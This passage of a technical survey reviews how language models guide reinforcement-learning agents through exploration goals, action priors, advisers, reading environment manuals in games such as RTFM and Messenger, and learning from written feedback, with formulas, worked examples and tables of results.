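After 5 million steps, the full method scored 33.8, compared with 24.8 for PPO and 28.4 for ELLM. It mined its first diamonds after about 3.7 million steps, while PPO and ELLM had mined none by 5 million. But it ran at 1,850 steps per second, so PPO could take about seven times as many steps in the same time. In a fast simulator, PPO may well be the better choice. Needing fewer steps matters more where each step is slow or risky, as on a robot.

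For robot arms, Luijkx, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Guided Task- and Affordance-Level Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, have an LM suggest several ways of doing each part of a task. In one task, the robot must put an open box into a cupboard without spilling its contents. The LM lists grasping the box from the side or the top, and placing it upright or flat. All of these sound reasonable, but some don't work, and the LM has no way of knowing which. The agent picks option i with probability

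p(i) ∝ exp(β V(s, g_i)) × c_i

where V is its estimate of the return if it pursues goal g_i, and β sets how strongly it prefers better estimates. The factor c_i starts high and shrinks each time the agent picks that option, down to a fixed minimum. Suppose that β is 5 and the side grasp looks better, at 0.8 against 0.3. With equal factors, the agent picks it 92 per cent of the time. If it has used the side grasp so often that its factor is down to a tenth of the other, it picks it only 55 per cent of the time and gives the top grasp another chance. Once both factors reach the minimum they cancel out, and only the estimated returns count.

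A simple controller then moves the gripper in a straight line towards the goal, and the policy learns a correction that the robot adds to this movement. The LM's plan gets the gripper to roughly the right place, and the robot learns from experience to avoid collisions. In simulation, the agent learned after about 50,000 steps to grasp the box from the side and place it upright.

Luijkx and colleagues compared their agent with one that learned from LM-written rewards and one that received 25 good demonstrations. In their learning curves, their agent usually learned fastest, though one version fell behind the agent with demonstrations when inserting a peg into a hole. On a real robot, the trained policy put the box away in 14 of 15 attempts. A controller that followed the LM's plan without learned correction hit the cupboard and failed every time. All LM queries take place before training,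 and a plan with two parts and two options for each needs seven queries.

The goals can also come from existing text. In *Select-to-Act*, Zhang, Koziak and Guo (2026) used RTFM, a game where the agent must fight monsters and each episode comes with a new document about which items to use. Their agent has one policy that picks a sentence from the document every ten steps and another that chooses actions with that sentence as an extra input. They compared it with txt2π, a policy that takes in the whole document at once, and Reader, which learns a world model and plans with it. The table gives the percentage of games won, after 1 million steps unless stated otherwise.

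| Game | txt2π | txt2π, 100 million steps | Reader | Select-to-Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One monster, simple wording, fixed order | 38 | 99 | 99 | 99 |
| One monster, natural wording, shuffled | 42 | 50 | 63 | 79 |
| Two monsters, simple wording, fixed order | 9 | 24 | 50 | 60 |
| Two monsters, natural wording, shuffled | 8 | 24 | 24 | 29 |

In the three harder games, Select-to-Act won more often than txt2π did with 100 times as much practice. Its lead over Reader is smaller, and uncertain in the second row because the runs varied widely. Some of the gain also comes from a learned model that predicts rewards, since the win rate dropped considerably when Zhang and colleagues removed that model.

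Picking a new sentence at every step worked noticeably worse than keeping one for ten steps. An agent that changes its plan at every step may never carry one out. The method takes little compute, because a small language model converts each sentence into a vector once and the agent stores the result.

### Preferences over actions

An LM can also influence every single action, by stating how probable each one would be for someone following an instruction. Hu and Sadigh (2023), in *Language Instructed Reinforcement Learning for Human-AI Coordination*, use these probabilities as a prior on the agent's choices. Apart from occasional random moves, their agent picks the action with the highest value of

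Q(s, a) + λ log p_LM(a | s)

where Q is the return the agent expects from the action and λ sets the strength of the prior. For PPO, they instead subtract a penalty that grows as the policy departs from the LM's probabilities.

"Language Instructed Reinforcement Learning for Human-AI Coordination" trains agents to cooperate with people in tasks where many strategies work equally well but people expect a particular one. In its simplest game, Alice can see which of five balls are worth taking, but she can only call out a number to Bob, who takes them. Any shared code would work, so reinforcement learning alone settles on an arbitrary one. When the instruction "Select the same number as Alice" is added, a prior from a language model steers Bob towards the code a person would expect. The language model, which had about 6 billion parameters, could not work out when Bob should stop, so he had to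 learn that from reward.

Keeping the prior permanently does no harm when several strategies are equally good, but it can when the LM gives a worse action a higher probability. In the grid game, the short route was worth 0.017 more than the safe one. If the LM gives the first move of the safe route a probability of 0.7 and the first move of the short one 0.1, then with λ = 0.01 the prior gives the safe route an advantage of 0.01 × log 7, or 0.019. The agent would keep taking the longer route even after learning that the short one is harmless. A builder who wants the prior only for exploration should reduce λ to zero during training. A prior probability of exactly zero is worse, because no experience can outweigh it, as with the strictly true or false hints in the bandit model.

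This design requires the LM to score every available action at each step. The agent can store and reuse the scores in a small game, but this saves little in a game where situations rarely repeat.

### Mixing an adviser with a policy

An adviser can also propose actions directly, and the agent can mix its proposals with its own policy:

π(a | s) = w(s) × p_LM(a | s) + (1 − w(s)) × π_agent(a | s)

The weight w(s) lies between 0 and 1. In the ten-choice task, suppose the adviser gives each correct action a probability of 0.7 and an untrained agent gives it 0.25. With equal weights, the mixture gives it 0.475, and the agent succeeds about once in 1,700 tries. If the adviser gives a needed action zero probability, the mixture still gives it 0.125. Another common method multiplies the two distributions instead of averaging them, so a zero from the adviser excludes the action.

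The adviser's weight should fall as the agent gains experience, since its own estimates become more reliable while the advice stays the same. A simple rule is

w(s) = k / (k + n(s))

where n(s) is how often the agent has been in state s, and k is the number of visits after which the two count equally. With k = 10, the weight starts at 1 and drops to 0.5 after ten visits and 0.09 after a hundred. It makes sense to count visits for each state (or group of similar states), because an agent that has practised the start of a task thousands of times may never have seen the end.

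*Guiding Reinforcement Learning Using Uncertainty-Aware Large Language Models* (Shoaeinaeini and Harrison, 2024) weights the LM's advice by how certain the LM is. The weight is w = 1 − H, where H is the entropy of the LM's action probabilities, which is 0 if it is certain of one action and 1 if it rates all actions equally. Because LMs are often overconfident, the method averages the results of several runs, each with a random tenth of the LM's units switched off.

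This can discount a well-calibrated adviser too heavily, because the adviser's probabilities already reflect its uncertainty and the weight counts it again. If the adviser puts 0.7 on one of four actions and 0.1 on each of the others, the entropy is 0.68, so its weight is only 0.32. In the ten-choice task, the untrained agent would then succeed about once in 11,000 tries, compared with once in 35 if it followed the advice alone.

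They tested the method on a small grid where the agent must fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. The adviser was BERT, an early LM, which they had trained on the correct actions for 21,500 states of this task. They report the area under the curve of reward per episode, over 3,040 episodes:

| Agent | Area under the curve |
|---|---|
| No advice | 938 |
| Advice, weight falling steadily to zero | 2,978 |
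| Advice weighted by confidence, one run of the LM | 4,240 |
| Advice weighted by confidence, several runs averaged | 4,319 |

Averaging over several runs of the LM added less than 2 per cent, which is too small a gain to be meaningful because every experiment used the same random seed. The large gain over no advice is real, but the adviser had already learned the correct actions from a program that could solve the task, and the comparison doesn't account for the resources used to produce those 21,500 answers.

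When the adviser's weight was steadily reduced, the reward fell too, apparently because the agent had not learned to act well without advice. The drop is therefore not clear evidence against reducing the adviser's influence. An agent that weights advice by the adviser's confidence can rely on a confident adviser to the end, so its score reflects the combined performance of agent and adviser. Only a test without the adviser would show what the agent had learned.

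### When to ask

Consulting an LM at every step takes a lot of compute and is unnecessary when the agent already knows what to do. A sensible rule is to ask only when the agent is unsure, and to give the answer less weight when the LM is also unsure. Shoaeinaeini and Harrison apply only the second part of this rule. In *When to ASK*, Monteiro, Gavenski and colleagues (2026) test the first part with an agent that asks only when its own uncertainty exceeds a threshold and then follows any valid answer.

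To measure uncertainty, they run the policy network 100 times on the same situation, each time with a random fifth of its units switched off. They add up how much the runs disagree with each other (a sign that the situation is unfamiliar) and how undecided the average run is (a sign that several actions look equally good). This sum is always equal to the entropy of the averaged probabilities:

U = −Σ_a p̄(a) log p̄(a)

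The threshold therefore can't be used to distinguish the two kinds of uncertainty. U is 0.69 whether every run gives "left" and "right" a probability of one half, or half of the runs are certain of "left" and the other half are certain of "right". In the first case, both directions may be fine and asking is unnecessary, while in the second the agent needs help.

Monteiro and colleagues tested their method on FrozenLake, a grid with holes where the agent earns 1 for reaching the goal and nothing otherwise. They first trained a policy with PPO for 20 million steps, then added LMs from the Qwen2.5 family without training the policy further. The table shows the average reward on new maps, with LM sizes in billions of parameters.

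| Test maps | PPO alone | With 3B LM | With 32B LM | With 72B LM | Steps on which the agent asked the 32B LM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6×6, same size as in training | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 32% |
| 8×8, same size as in training | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 43% |
| 4×4, after training on 8×8 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 100% |
| 6×6, after training on 8×8 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 100% |
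| 7×7, after training on 8×8 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 100% |

On maps of the same size, advice brought no real benefit. The agent queried the 32B model on up to 57 per cent of steps, but the answers never changed its actions. Advice from the 3B model changed some actions, which lowered the reward on 8×8 maps.

On smaller maps, the policy was useless by itself but did much better with help from the two largest LMs. The threshold let the agent consult them at every step, so these results don't show that asking selectively works. They do show that a large enough LM can navigate a small grid when its prompt lists the surrounding tiles and tells it to choose a safe move towards the goal. A few lines of ordinary code could follow the same rule, but Monteiro and colleagues did not include such a baseline. They argue that combining the policy with an LM is what matters, because LMs alone scored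 close to zero, but that result comes from maps the same size as those used in training, not the smaller ones.

The agent trained on 8×8 maps never queried the 32B model on the 7×7 maps used for tuning, but queried it at every step on the 7×7 test maps. One fixed threshold would hardly produce such a jump between similar maps, so the test runs presumably used a lower one.

Because the policy had finished training, it never learned from the advice and would have to keep asking for it. An agent that asks while it is still learning could become less uncertain with practice. Its uncertainty would then fall below the threshold in more and more states, and it would ask less often without anyone setting a schedule.

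### Varied prompts for robots that read instructions

A vision-language-action (VLA) model is a policy network that receives camera images and a text instruction and outputs a robot's movements. Random variation in these movements makes the arm wobble but seldom leads the robot to try a different approach, whereas changing the instruction can. *Prompt Driven Exploration* (Jiang, Marangola and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that picked up a mug when told to "close the microwave". When told to "push on the microwave door until it shuts", the same model sometimes closed the door, without further training.

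In this method, a vision-language model watches videos of failed attempts and rewrites the instruction. The robot keeps one version for a whole attempt, much as Thompson sampling picks one guess and acts on it. The reward still depends on the original task, so even an odd or ungrammatical instruction is useful if it leads to success. PPO then makes the successful movements more likely under both the new and original wording. As the policy improves, the robot practises more often with the original wording, which is the only one it will receive after training.

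Jiang and colleagues use three simulated tasks as examples. The table gives success rates in per cent before the first policy update and after 120 updates.

| Source of variation | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random movements | 0 → 94 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| Random changes to the network | 0 → 0 | 33 → 0 | 47 → 0 |
| Rewritten instructions | 24 → 100 | 4 → 78 | 0 → 82 |

In tasks 2 and 3, random changes to the network produced far more early successes than the rewritten instructions did, but the policy lost them during training. Early successes in these tasks were useful only if they carried over to the policy the robot would use later, and practice with both wordings probably helped with this.

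The wording of the instructions also mattered. When Jiang and colleagues replaced the rewritten instructions with random paraphrases, the robot learned about as well as it did with random movements. On three tasks with a real robot arm, the method needed half as many attempts to exceed the final success rate of PPO with random movements. The method calls the vision-language model only during a warm-up before RL begins. In simulation, this warm-up takes about 60,000 steps.

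New wording can only produce movements the model has already learned. The method also helps less where the policy already succeeds often. Jiang and colleagues tried it on language models learning to solve programming problems. It sped up early training, but ordinary RL performed better by the end.

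## Reading about an environment before acting in it

The methods so far help an agent with a task it keeps practising. Text can also prepare an agent for an environment with unfamiliar rules, as a rulebook prepares a person for a new board game. The usual tool is a language-conditioned policy, π(a | s, text), which chooses actions based on the current state and a description of the environment. The agent trains on many environments, each with its own description, and then acts in new ones.

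### Why the rules have to vary

In one example, a dragon stands between a fire sword on the left and an ice sword on the right. The agent earns a reward of 1 if it attacks with the sword that the dragon is weak to, and −1 if it attacks with the other. In half of the episodes the text is "the dragon is weak to fire", so the agent should go left. In the other half it is "the dragon is weak to ice", so the agent should go right.

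The scene looks identical both times. A policy that ignores the text therefore goes left with the same probability p in both cases, and its share of wins is

½ × p + ½ × (1 − p) = ½

No amount of practice gets it above one half, while an agent that reads can win every time.

If nine in ten training dragons are weak to fire, a policy that always goes left wins 90 per cent of the games and gets an average reward of 0.8. Reading could raise that average by only 0.2, so the reward does little to train the policy to read.

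A worse case is a training set where every dragon is weak to fire and every troll is weak to ice. An agent can then learn each weakness from the monster alone, without reading the text, even though the text changes from episode to episode. An agent that has memorised these pairs will lose every game once the weaknesses are swapped. A good test therefore gives familiar things roles they never had in training, and a score below chance is a sign that the agent has memorised the old ones.

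### From one manual to millions of rule sets

In early work from 2011, Branavan, Silver and Barzilay built an agent that played a single strategy game, Civilization, and read the game's manual. Hanjie, Zhong and Narasimhan (2021) describe its design in *Grounding Language to Entities and Dynamics for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*. The agent analysed the grammar of the manual's sentences, turned the result into numerical features, and used these to estimate the value of each action. The text therefore affected the estimates directly, whereas Wu and colleagues' Atari agent turned text into a reward. But if the rules never change, an agent can in principle learn the same things from practice, so better play in one game is weak evidence that the agent could use a manual to learn another.

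RTFM, the game in which Select-to-Act picks one sentence at a time, changes the rules in every episode. *RTFM* (Zhong, Rocktäschel and Grefenstette, 2019) gives an example where the goal is to defeat the Order of the Forest. According to the document the agent reads, goblins belong to the Order, and fanatical weapons beat fire monsters. The board holds a fire goblin, a poison bat, a fanatical sword and an arcane hammer. The agent has to work out that the goblin is the target, fetch the sword, keep away from the bat and then attack. It can carry only one item, and the monsters chase it much of the time.

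There are more than 2 million such environments, and no assignment of monsters to teams or of weapons to elements appears in both training and testing. For comparison, an agent that picks one of the two items and one of the two monsters at random wins about 25 per cent of the games, and one that finds the right monster but picks a random item wins about 50 per cent.

In the simplest version, with stationary monsters and plain wording, a standard convolutional network won 25 per cent of games with unseen rules. A network that uses the text to adjust how it processes the board won 49 per cent. The network by Zhong and colleagues, txt2π, also uses the board to adjust which parts of the document count, and it won 83 per cent. When they removed any one of its main parts, its win rate fell to about 50 per cent, and these weaker agents often picked up a random item before attacking the right monster.

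The full game has moving monsters, several monsters per team and more natural wording. Trained on it from scratch for 100 million frames, txt2π won 23 per cent of its training games on a small board, no better than guessing both choices. Zhong and colleagues then used a curriculum, which means training on easier versions first. They began with the simplest game for 100 million frames, then added moving monsters, teams and natural wording one at a time, training for 50 million frames after each addition. This raised the win rate to 65 per cent. The curriculum involved two and a half times as much training in total, but an agent performing at chance level would probably not have gained much from more training on the full game.

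The agents trained on small boards won an average of 55 per cent of games with unseen rules, and those trained on large boards won 43 per cent. People solve the game consistently, but the agents' results varied widely between training runs. Zhong and colleagues describe some policies that won about 80 per cent of the time and chose items correctly, and others that won about 50 per cent and sometimes chose the wrong item.

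### Linking names to symbols

RTFM makes grounding easy because the board itself is written in words, so the "goblin" on the board matches the "goblin" in the document. Hanjie and colleagues removed this shared wording in a game called Messenger, where the agent has to fetch a message and carry it to a goal while avoiding an enemy. Twelve kinds of entity, such as a plane, a dog or a mage, can take any of these roles, and each appears on the board as an arbitrary symbol. Crowd workers wrote 5,316 descriptions of them, such as "the mugger rushing away is the opposition posing a serious threat". The agent has to learn which symbol is the "mugger" from its reward alone.

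Their network, EMMA, uses attention, a method for letting one item draw information from others according to how well they match. Each symbol e has a query vector q_e. Each sentence z has a key vector k_z, which represents what the sentence is about, and a value vector v_z, which represents the information it gives, such as a role. The network compares every symbol with every sentence:

weight of sentence z for symbol e = exp(q_e · k_z / √d) / (sum of the same term over all sentences)

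Here d is the length of the vectors. If the plane's scaled scores for three sentences are 4, 1 and 0, the best-matching sentence gets 94 per cent of the weight. EMMA averages the value vectors with these weights and puts the result on the board in place of the plane's symbol. The rest of the network then receives something close to "holds the message" at that position, so whatever it has learned about fetching messages from dogs also applies to planes. When the plane matches the wrong sentence, the agent runs into an enemy and loses, and training adjusts the queries and keys.

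The test games use familiar entities in new roles. An entity that is the goal or the message in a test game never had that role in training. In stage 1, the easiest of three, nothing moves and the agent only has to step onto the right one of three entities. The version of txt2π that Hanjie and colleagues adapted to Messenger won 98 per cent of the training games at this stage but only 2.5 per cent of the test games, which is less than the 7.8 per cent won by random play. It had most likely memorised which entities to approach, as with the dragon and the troll. EMMA won 88 per cent in training and 85 per cent in the test games.

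Hanjie and colleagues also checked whether simple word counts could link words to symbols. If planes appear with different entities in different games, "aircraft" is the one word that always appears with them. A program that matched words to symbols by such counts won 97 per cent of those training games in stage 1. In other games, the same three entities always appeared together, so the words for all three occurred equally often with each symbol. The program won 51 per cent of these games, while EMMA did about equally well in both kinds. EMMA had evidently learned some of the links from the consequences of its actions.

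Stage 3 adds decoys that have the same name as the message or the goal and differ from them only in how they move. EMMA won 10 per cent of the test games. A version that received the correct sentence for every entity won 80 per cent, so the main difficulty was connecting words like "fleeing" or "chasing" with movement on the board rather than playing the game.

### Learning to predict from text

A policy that maps text to actions has trouble with remarks that don't call for any particular action. *Learning to Model the World With Language* (Lin, Du and colleagues, 2024) gives the example "I put the bowls away". A robot cleaning up should move on to the next job, while a robot serving dinner should get the bowls. The right action depends on the task, but either robot can use the remark to predict that it will see bowls if it opens the cabinet.

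The Dynalang agent learns what text means by using it to predict the future. This works for both descriptions and commands. "The bottle is in the living room" helps the agent predict what it will see there, and "get the bottle" helps it predict a reward for picking the bottle up. Predictions also provide a training signal at every step, including the many steps without a reward.

At each step, Dynalang receives one image and one token of text, and then

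1. it compresses both, together with its memory of earlier steps, into an internal state;
2. it predicts the next internal state from the current one and the chosen action;
3. it reconstructs the image and the text from the internal state, and predicts the reward and whether the episode continues.

The errors in steps 2 and 3 train this world model. The policy then practises on sequences that the world model generates, so most of its practice happens outside the real environment. Since text arrives one token at a time, a person can talk to the agent while it acts.

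Lin and colleagues tested this in HomeGrid, a simulated home with 38 tasks. Besides the task, the agent received hints about where objects were or which action would open a bin, or corrections such as "no, turn around". After 50 million steps, Dynalang scored higher with each kind of hint than with the task alone. R2D2, a model-free method, got worse as the language became more varied, although it could use corrections. Each result comes from only two training runs.

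Of the agents compared in the Dynalang paper, only Dynalang made real progress on stage 3 of Messenger, but the learning curves show performance on the training games. Nguyen and Lee (2025), in *Language-conditioned world model improves policy generalization by reading environmental descriptions*, retrained Dynalang with the published code and found that it won almost none of the unseen games. They suspect that it lacks an explicit way to tie each sentence to an entity. A world model can presumably memorise roles as easily as a policy can, since it can predict rewards quite well in the training games by learning that the dog is usually the goal.

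Nguyen and Lee combined the two ideas in LED-WM, a world model with an attention step like EMMA's. The query for each entity also includes a record of how it has moved relative to the agent. At every step this is the product

(direction from the agent to the entity) · (direction of the entity's last move)

where both directions are vectors of length 1. The result is 1 for an entity that flees straight away from the agent and −1 for one that comes straight at it, so the network no longer has to work out "chasing" from raw positions.

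The table gives the percentage of unseen games won. CRL is a method from 2023 that counters false links between names and roles.

| Agent | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| txt2π | 2.5 | 0.3 | 2.6 |
| EMMA, trained in stages | 85 | 85 | 10 |
| CRL | 88 | 76 | 32 |
| LED-WM | 100 | 52 | 35 |
| EMMA with the correct links supplied | 97 | 87 | 80 |
| Expert human players | 98 | 98 | 84 |

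Nguyen and Lee's table gives EMMA win rates of 95 per cent in stage 2 and 22 per cent in stage 3, but those are for training games. EMMA's lead over LED-WM in stage 2 depends on its earlier practice in stage 1. Without that practice, it won 45 per cent of games.

"Unseen" can mean several things, and agents cope with some of them much better than others. In Messenger and its variants, a test game can differ from the training games in these ways:

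- **Wording.** The description uses new synonyms or sentence forms. EMMA still won 75 per cent of stage 2 test games with synonyms it had never met.
- **Company.** Familiar entities appear together for the first time. In a variant built to test this, LED-WM scored 1.31 points on average out of a possible 1.5.
- **Roles.** A familiar entity has a new role. This is the test that txt2π failed and EMMA passed.
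- **Movement.** The entities move in a new mix of ways. In stage 2, training games always have one chaser, one fleeing entity and one that stays put, while a test game can have three chasers. LED-WM won 97 per cent of unseen games with the familiar mix, but only 52 per cent with new mixes.

Missing text is also a problem. When Hanjie and colleagues deleted one sentence from the manual, EMMA's win rate in stage 2 fell from 85 to 33 per cent, even though a careful reader could often infer the missing role by elimination.

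### When to describe and when to instruct

The documents in RTFM and Messenger mostly describe the environment, so the agent has to work out what to do. A helper who can see the board could instead name the right move. In *How to talk so AI will learn*, Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022) use a guide advising a mushroom picker to model the choice between describing the environment and naming an action.

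Each mushroom has a colour and a texture, and its value is the sum of the two. Green is worth +2, red 0 and blue −2, while spotted is worth +1, solid 0 and striped −1. A patch contains three of the nine possible mushrooms, and the picker takes one. The guide sees only the first patch but knows that the picker will visit H patches in all. A helpful guide chooses the message with the highest

U = (1/H) × U_present + (1 − 1/H) × U_future

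where U_present is the expected value of the picker's choice in this patch and U_future the expected value in an average patch.

An instruction names a mushroom to pick. If a later patch doesn't contain that mushroom, the picker chooses at random. A description gives the value of one feature, and the picker uses this information to favour mushrooms that seem more valuable.

Say the first patch has a spotted red mushroom (worth 1), a striped red one (−1) and a spotted blue one (−1). The instruction "take the spotted red one" earns 1 point here, and 0.25 on average in each later patch. The description "green is worth +2" is useless here, since nothing is green, and a random choice earns −0.33. In each later patch it earns 1.28. The expected totals are:

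| Patches visited | "Take the spotted red one" | "Green is worth +2" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | −0.33 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 0.94 |
| 3 | 1.50 | 2.22 |
| 5 | 2.00 | 4.77 |

The instruction is better for one or two patches, and the description is better for three or more. Sumers and colleagues found that instructions become more useful relative to descriptions when a patch holds more mushrooms, because an instruction can always identify the best mushroom, while a description of one feature often can't.

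People then played the guide. The analysis covers 99 participants, who each advised 28 tourists. Participants mostly gave instructions when a tourist would visit only the patch in view, and mostly gave descriptions when the tourist would visit more patches afterward.

An agent can also learn more from an instruction than which move to make, by inferring what values would have led a helpful guide to give it. For example, "Take the spotted red one" is evidence that spots or redness are good. Sumers and colleagues gave the participants' messages to several learners, which then kept learning from their own picks. Regret here is the number of points lost over 25 picks compared with always making the best choice.

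| Learner | Regret |
|---|---|
| No messages | 12.14 |
| Takes messages literally | 10.23 |
| Infers the guide's reasons, and also how far ahead the guide is planning | 9.55 |
| Infers the guide's reasons, knowing how far ahead the guide is planning | 9.42 |

On average, inferring the guide's reasons raised the value of later choices by 0.42 after an instruction but lowered it by 0.07 after a description. The learners' model of the guide allowed for exaggeration, such as calling spots +2, but participants nearly always gave the true value, so taking descriptions literally worked better.

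Descriptions are easy to use in this model, because the picker only has to add two numbers to turn a description into a choice. In RTFM, the agent has to reason through several steps and then find a route past the monsters. An agent that can't do this is better off with an instruction, even if it has to ask for another one in every new situation.

### What reading costs to learn

An agent that has learned to read can play a new game without practising it first, but learning to read takes a great deal of practice. The full RTFM curriculum took 250 million frames. LED-WM trained for 10 million steps on stage 2 of Messenger, where a game lasts at most 32 steps, so it played more than 300,000 games. That took a day on a data-centre graphics processor, and stage 3 took three days, although Messenger has only twelve entities and three roles. Whether this training is worthwhile depends on how many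 new environments the agent will meet.

An agent can learn part of what it needs from text without matching episodes. Lin and colleagues trained Dynalang's world model on 2 million short stories before the agent played Messenger. Dynalang then did better on the stage 2 training games than a version that used ready-made word representations from T5, a pretrained language model.

More recent agents usually keep a pretrained LM fixed and train only the parts around it. LED-WM does this with T5, and Select-to-Act does it with MiniLM, a small LM. Select-to-Act needed far less practice than txt2π, but Zhang and colleagues did not test it without the pretrained LM, so its other parts may explain more of the reduction than the LM does. They also don't report holding back any rules for testing, but few episodes can have repeated an earlier one exactly, because there were millions of possible environments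 and only a million steps.

New wording is still a serious obstacle for this agent. In games with two monsters, shuffling the sentences lowered its win rate only from 60 to 55 per cent, but natural wording lowered it to 30 per cent, not far above the 25 per cent that guessing would give. A planner with a perfect simulator won 83 per cent, so the difficulty of the game doesn't explain the low win rate. A small fixed LM that turns each sentence into a single vector probably loses details the agent needs to connect sentences.

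Large LMs can avoid training across environments. Lehrach and colleagues have an LM write a program that simulates each game, using its rulebook and a few recorded games. In card games, these recordings normally had to include the hidden cards. Lehrach and colleagues also propose a version that doesn't need the hidden cards. The LM writes a second program that guesses the hidden events, and the two programs together must reproduce everything the player saw.

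It is harder to tell whether an agent has read the text if it uses a pretrained LM. The LM may have learned in pretraining that fire-breathing dragons are weak to ice, and will then choose the ice sword with or without the manual. Rules that contradict common expectations avoid this problem. *Learn2Play Bench* (2026) has 20 types of game with invented rules, some of which deliberately contradict what players know from other games. Agents are not told the rules and must discover them over repeated episodes. Giving half of the agents a correct description of the rules would turn the benchmark into a test of reading.

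Reading a manual at the start is also not enough if the rules change during play. In the puzzle game Baba Is You, the player changes the rules by pushing word blocks into new sentences. *Baba is LLM* (2025) reports that the reasoning models of the time still had difficulty with such changes. An agent can also keep its own manual up to date. In *Cogito, Ergo Ludo* (2025), a language model compares successful and failed games and revises a rulebook for the next attempt.

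New visual settings are the least tested. Messenger shows its entities as symbols and RTFM as words, so neither tests whether an agent can recognise an unfamiliar creature by sight. Lin and colleagues trained Dynalang in photorealistic scans of real homes, using about 10,800 written navigation instructions. It succeeded more often than R2D2 but less often than specialised methods. These success rates come from the homes it trained in, so they don't measure how well it navigates new ones.

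## Learning from written feedback on the agent's own attempts

Someone writing a manual can't know which mistakes a particular agent will make, but someone who has watched an attempt can comment on the mistakes in it. When an agent dies on the grid board, the missing reward doesn't show which of its moves was wrong. The comment "you turned too early and hit yellow" identifies the wrong move and hints at a better one.

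### Learning from comments alone

Xu, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees*, study an agent that receives comments and nothing else. At each step it picks an action from a fixed list and gets a text in return. The action also earns a reward between 0 and 1, but the agent never sees it. Like Sumers and colleagues, Xu and colleagues measure regret, the expected shortfall from always taking the best action:

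Regret(T) = (R_max − R_1) + (R_max − R_2) + … + (R_max − R_T)

An agent's regret stops growing once it finds the best action, but grows by 0.2 at every step if it settles for an action worth 0.2 less.

The agent reasons about hypotheses, which are texts that describe the problem in enough detail to determine the reward and written feedback for every action. For a system that recommends films, a hypothesis could be a description of what the user likes. The agent can work out which actions are good under any hypothesis, for example by prompting an LM, but it doesn't know which hypothesis is true.

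The agent learns from a comment by using a verifier, a function that takes an action, the comment on it and a hypothesis, and returns 0 if they are compatible and a penalty of up to 1 if they are not. Suppose the agent has to guess each toss of a coin, and its three hypotheses are that the coin lands heads with probability 0, 0.1 or 0.5. It guesses heads and reads "match". The verifier rejects 0, because a coin that never lands heads could not have matched the guess. The other two hypotheses remain, although one of them is false. Bayes' rule, unlike the verifier, would also favour 0.5 over 0.1. If the agent reads "miss" instead, all three hypotheses remain. If it reads "miss, and the coin seems to favour tails" after that same toss, a good verifier can use the extra wording to reject 0.5.

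### Ten options at each of five steps

Xu and colleagues measure how hard such a problem is by its transfer eluder dimension. This is the length of the longest sequence of actions in which each new action's reward is still uncertain after the agent has read the comments on all the earlier ones. The dimension is small when the comments are informative, because the agent needs only a few of them to predict the remaining rewards. It is infinite when the comments are random text.

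Formally, an action a holds no surprise after the actions a_1, …, a_n if any two hypotheses η and η′ that satisfy

Σ_i (average penalty of η on the comments that η′ would produce for a_i − lowest achievable average penalty) ≤ ε²

also satisfy |r_η(a) − r_η′(a)| ≤ ε, where r_η(a) is the reward of a under η. In other words, if the comments so far cannot separate two hypotheses, the two must nearly agree on what a is worth. The dimension is the length of the longest sequence in which every action fails this test when its turn comes, for some tolerance no smaller than ε.

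The main example is a solution with several steps, where the reward is 1 if every step is right and 0 otherwise. With ten options at each of five steps, only one of the 100,000 possible solutions is correct.

| What the comment contains | Formula (S options, L steps) | Order of the dimension here | Most attempts a systematic learner needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only whether the whole solution is right | S^L | 100,000 | 100,000 |
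| The position of the first mistake | S × L | 50 | 46 |
| The first mistake and its correction | L | 5 | 6 |
| The full solution | constant | constant | 2 |

The third column gives the order of a complexity measure, without constant factors, rather than a number of attempts. The last column counts the attempts directly, which is possible in a problem this simple. If the comment gives the position of the first mistake, the agent can be wrong at most nine times at each of the five steps, so it succeeds by its 46th attempt. A sixth step would multiply the number of attempts in the first row by ten but add only nine to the number in the second.

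Xu and colleagues also prove that, by this measure, learning from comments is never harder than learning from rewards, as long as the verifier can distinguish any two hypotheses that imply different rewards. Giving the same comment after every attempt, such as "Nice try", would not meet that condition.

### An algorithm that eliminates hypotheses

Their algorithm, HELiX, does the following at each step:

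1. It keeps every hypothesis whose average penalty so far is close to the lowest.
2. If one action is the best under all remaining hypotheses, it takes that action.
3. Otherwise it picks the hypothesis that promises the highest reward and takes the action that is best under it.

The second step stops the agent from exploring when the remaining disagreements no longer affect what it should do. The third step is optimistic exploration. The agent earns a high reward if the promising hypothesis is true, and otherwise the comment should help eliminate it.

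Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors in T, Xu and colleagues prove that regret over T steps grows no faster than

T^(3/4) × (log N)^(1/4) × √d

where d is the transfer eluder dimension and N is roughly the number of hypotheses that differ in substance. Since this grows more slowly than T, the average regret per step goes to zero, though it takes 16 times as many steps to halve the bound on it. If the verifier's penalty is a squared error, the first factor improves to √T, and four times as many steps are enough.

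The general bound is very loose. Regret can never exceed T, so if one ignores N and the constants, the bound is informative only once T is greater than d². For the first row of the table, that means ten billion steps, whereas trying every solution in turn takes 100,000. The result guarantees that HELiX eventually learns, with a stronger guarantee for better comments, but it doesn't predict how long learning will take.

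No computer can list every possible text, so the practical version uses an LM to generate several lines of thought that fit the comments so far. Each serves as a hypothesis, and the LM proposes the best action under each one. An LM then scores every action under every hypothesis, so five hypotheses with one action each require 25 scores for one move.

Xu and colleagues tested this on text versions of Battleship and Minesweeper with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. HELiX collected more reward than the same LM writing one line of thought and acting on it, and the margin was large in Minesweeper, where a player has to gather information first. It also did better than a version without step 2. The curves plot reward against moves in the game, not calls to the LM, and HELiX needs many more calls. All the agents received the same comments, so the experiment tests how HELiX explores and doesn't show whether agents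 learn more from comments than from scores.

The theory also assumes that the state doesn't change, so an action is worth the same whenever the agent takes it, which is not true of most tasks in which a robot or a game character moves around. The verifier may make mistakes, but the true hypothesis must still have the lowest average penalty. If a commentator regularly blames the wrong step, HELiX can discard the true hypothesis. The dimension is also not a lower bound on difficulty. If each comment names the best action but the rewards could be anything, the dimension is infinite, yet HELiX finishes in one step because all the hypotheses have the same best action.

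### Training a model on its own hindsight

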